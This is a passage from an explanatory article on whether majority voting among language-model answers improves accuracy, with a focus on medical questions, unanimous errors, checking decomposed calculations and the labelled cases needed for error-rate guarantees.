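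The fifth, the "surprisingly popular" rule, picks the answer that gets more votes than respondents predicted. Suppose 80% of people answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average people predict that 92% will. "No" gets 20% of the votes instead of the predicted 8%, so the rule correctly chooses "no". The rule works only if some respondents know the truth and expect others to get it wrong.

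None of the five rules consistently beat a single answer. The table shows average single-answer accuracy and then majority-vote accuracy, at a temperature of 1.0.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | BoolQ | Forecasting | Com2Sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.3% → 28.7% | 61.1% → 61.0% | 52.6% → 53.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.1% → 11.7% | 74.0% → 79.9% | 50.1% → 49.3% | 62.5% → 38.9% |
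| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.7% → 8.7% | 80.1% → 80.0% | 49.3% → 45.4% | 65.0% → 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2% → 25.1% | 74.8% → 77.0% | 49.8% → 50.0% | 51.7% → 28.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4% → 20.2% | 69.9% → 69.9% | 51.8% → 52.1% | 75.6% → 77.1% |

The other rules were just as inconsistent. On BoolQ, weighting votes by expected popularity raised Gemma's accuracy to 69.9% but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's to 66.9%. Pooling the votes of all five models, 125 per question, did not produce a rule that worked on all four sets.

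The large losses on Com2Sense look like a scoring problem. For voting to lower GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 62.5% to 38.9%, the model's single answers would have to be right at least 39% of the time, on average, on the questions where the vote was wrong. Many of those votes would then be close, and the winner would often change from one set of samples to the next. But the winning answer changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of Com2Sense cases. The single-answer scores may include responses that were not part of the vote.

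Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the lack of gains to models making the same mistakes. To test whether models agree even when there is nothing to know, the researchers gave them 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was as high as 0.35 for some pairs of models. Different models can therefore agree without shared knowledge of the question. The test does not show how much of their agreement on real questions has the same cause.

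### How far the negative result goes

In two-option questions, all the wrong votes go to the same answer. In that respect they are the least favourable setting for voting, although the researchers describe them as the most favourable. The majority-vote prompts also asked for only YES or NO, without a written chain of thought, so the experiment did not test self-consistency as Wang and colleagues had defined it.

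The expert-level set has only 35 questions, so each is worth almost three percentage points. Humanity's Last Exam also screened out questions that leading models could answer. Models are likely to favour the wrong answer on the yes-or-no questions that remain, so low scores there are weak evidence about expert questions in general. On the forecasting questions, single answers were about as accurate as a coin toss, so voting had very little chance of improving accuracy.

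In early results on self-consistency, voting raised PaLM's GSM8K accuracy by nearly 18 points without a verifier. Researchers used the answer key only to score the chosen answers. These results contradict another claim by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, that voting works in mathematics because verifiers can filter out wrong answers.

Their own mathematics data also suggest a simpler explanation. They drew 200 samples for each of 128 MATH problems, and the most common answer was wrong on only 3.9–25.8% of problems, depending on the model. Voting worked on the rest because the correct answer was already the most common one. The narrower conclusion that voting cannot distinguish a common right answer from a common wrong one still holds, in mathematics as much as in medicine.

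### Voting on medical questions

In medicine, average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist marked each wrong option that could plausibly lead to significant harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on it. The researchers called choosing such an option a high-risk error.

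Eight models answered every question once with greedy decoding and again by majority vote, usually among 20 samples. Voting raised average accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0% and reduced high-risk errors from 9.4% to 9.1%. On 6.9% of the questions, the samples agreed strongly on a harmful option, so about three quarters of the high-risk errors that remained after voting would have looked reliable if judged by agreement.

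Better information helped far more. When the researchers gave 34 models a short explanation written by a clinician, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1% and high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the explanations, so these results are an upper limit on what a search for evidence could achieve. Searching a radiology reference site raised accuracy only to 76.0% and lowered high-risk errors only to 9.6%.

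*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 94 cases with images. Voting among 20 answers raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 46 correct cases to 52, the only statistically significant change. GPT-5 went from 63 to 64, GPT-4o from 41 to 44 and Gemini 3 Pro from 70 to 68. Voting can therefore help on medical questions, but a gain with one model does not mean another will improve.

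Voting may also be more useful for models with medical training. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula, 2026) compared Google's Gemma models with MedGemma versions trained on medical data. MedGemma led by 4.6 points when the models answered directly and by 15.7 when they voted among five chains of thought. This comparison does not separate the effect of the vote from that of the written reasoning. No combination of model and prompt in the study reached a passing score on a set of Israeli specialist exams.

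Unanimous votes can often be wrong. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers to each question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, mainly using Qwen3-8B. All eight answers matched on 746 questions, and on 100 of those (13.4%) the answer was wrong. On a harder, expert-level set, 79.0% of unanimous answers were wrong.

The rate was much lower in *Collaborative intelligence in AI*, in which several copies of one model answered 325 questions from US medical licensing exams. The copies agreed from the start on 261 questions, and seven of those answers (2.7%) were wrong. Unanimous answers therefore have no single error rate that a user could look up.

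Wang, Wang and Yang also tried to catch wrong answers that all the samples agreed on. They searched for documents that contradicted the answer, then had the model answer again. The model changed its wrong answers 14.0–26.5% of the time and its right ones 3.3–5.5% of the time. A change is a useful warning that the original answer may be wrong, but the model kept most of its wrong answers.

### How decomposition helps a person check

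A number is hard to check on its own. If the model also lists the values and steps behind it, a checker can compare the values with their source, check the units and redo the arithmetic.

For example, doctors use the Cockcroft–Gault formula to estimate how fast a patient's kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, which can affect drug doses. The estimate in millilitres per minute is

(140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for women.

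For a 70-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL, the result is about 33. If the model leaves out the factor for women, it gets 39, which looks plausible but could lead to too high a dose. If it enters the creatinine level as 133 µmol/L without converting it to mg/dL, it gets 0.4, which a doctor would probably notice. A written list of steps makes both mistakes easy to find.

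In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied MedCalc-Bench, a set of patient notes with calculation questions. The usual test accepts a final answer within 5% of the correct value. The researchers instead required the formula, the values taken from the note, the arithmetic and the final answer all to be correct. GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. A stricter rounding rule may explain some of the drop, but the researchers also found a correct final answer that relied on several invented steps.

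The paper's own system looks up the formula and has the model write a short program to do the arithmetic. On questions that use an equation, Qwen3-8B scored 74.5% with the system, up from 38.1% with chain of thought. On questions that use scoring rules, such as points for each symptom, GPT-4o scored 51.0% with the system but 62.2% with one worked example. The look-up and the program fix faulty formulas and arithmetic, but the model can still misjudge what a patient's note means.

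Voting can also be applied to the parts of a task. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that assigns US medical billing codes. A model judges each element of a patient's visit several times, the system takes a vote on each element, and a fixed decision tree turns the results into a code. A reviewer can see which element led to the final code, and an error in any element could make the bill incorrect. When an element has no majority, the system picks the first prediction in a sorted list, though a tie would be a good reason to ask a person.

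### Was the question split correctly?

Even if every step is right, the steps may not answer the question. Suppose an engineer needs the largest bending moment in a 6-metre beam that carries 5 kilonewtons per metre. The model lists the load and the length, applies the formula wL²/8 and gets 22.5 kilonewton-metres. The arithmetic and units are correct, but this formula is for a beam that rests on supports at both ends. If the beam is fixed at one end and free at the other, the correct formula is wL²/2, which gives 90 kilonewton-metres, and a beam sized for 22.5 could fail.

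Checking the listed steps would not find this error, because the list omits how the beam is supported. It could also omit a load, such as snow. The checker therefore has to consider what the problem requires before reading the model's list, or the list may shape what they look for.

Mathematics has a partial solution to this problem. Large Lean projects often start from a "blueprint", which Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a map of every formal statement in a proof and their dependencies. Volunteers can then prove one statement at a time. Lean also checks that the statements together prove the theorem, so it would expose a missing step. No comparable tool checks whether a list of sub-questions covers everything relevant to a patient's care or a beam's design.

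### Why an error guarantee needs labelled cases

Suppose that, for each of 500 questions, 90% of a model's samples give the same answer. The samples would look the same whether those answers were all right or all wrong, so any guarantee about the error rate requires checking answers against ones known to be correct.

If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below e, a user needs this chance to be at most 5%. That takes 59 cases without an error for a 5% rate, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Every error found raises the number required. To make such a claim about unanimous answers, the user needs this many unanimous cases, because cases with split votes provide no evidence about unanimous ones.

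Choosing a method and measuring it on the same cases makes the result look too good. Li and Long tried 25 combinations of prompt, temperature and number of votes with GPT-4.1 mini, and picked the one with the fewest errors on 150 GSM8K problems. They then calculated an upper limit on its error rate that should hold 95% of the time, but the error rate on the remaining problems exceeded it in 22.5% of trials. A limit that accounts for having picked the best combination avoids this problem but is looser. In a smaller comparison with 659 labelled problems, that limit was 10.9%, while the error rate on new problems was 3.9%.

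Wang, Wang and Yang used labelled cases to decide which unanimous medical answers to accept, with a limit of 15% on the error rate. Their rule accepted about 55% of the answers, and 9.0% of those were wrong. Accepting every unanimous answer would have given an error rate of 13.4%, already under the limit. The rule rejected so many because it had to allow for chance in a limited number of labelled cases. With more labelled cases, it accepted about 90%. The guarantee on the error rate assumes that later questions resemble the labelled ones, so it might not hold at a new hospital or for a new type of patient.

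### A procedure for a new task

Someone who wants to use either method for technical work can test it in five steps:

1. Collect cases with known answers from the same work, and have an expert check the answers. Wang, Xia and colleagues had to remove 108 of the 1,048 cases in MedCalc-Bench because they were faulty or out of date.
2. Measure the accuracy of single answers and of votes on the same cases, and count serious errors separately. Choose the prompt and the number of votes on one part of the set, then measure the result on the rest.
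3. Read every unanimous error. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models gave matching answers that counted as wrong on six GPQA questions. Two of the six were correct answers in an unexpected format, and the others came from assumptions about chemistry or physics that the models shared.
4. Change the wording and order of the prompt, and shuffle any answer options. In a small test by Romanov and Niederer (2025), in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, a model had to identify a laboratory protocol. It failed all ten times when the background text came before the task, and succeeded all ten times when the task came first. Repeating the first prompt would not have revealed that the order was the problem.
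5. Test each answer with code, a calculation or a source where possible, and send whatever remains to an expert. Include a random sample of unanimous answers, because a system that refers only disagreements will never send a unanimous error to anyone.

Adding different models to the vote does not replace checking. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models that judged other models' answers. Under the standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), these ten judges are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges.

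The expert should also reach a judgement before seeing the model's answer. Wang, Wang and Yang cite a randomised trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the physicians had been trained to use AI and could choose whether to consult it.
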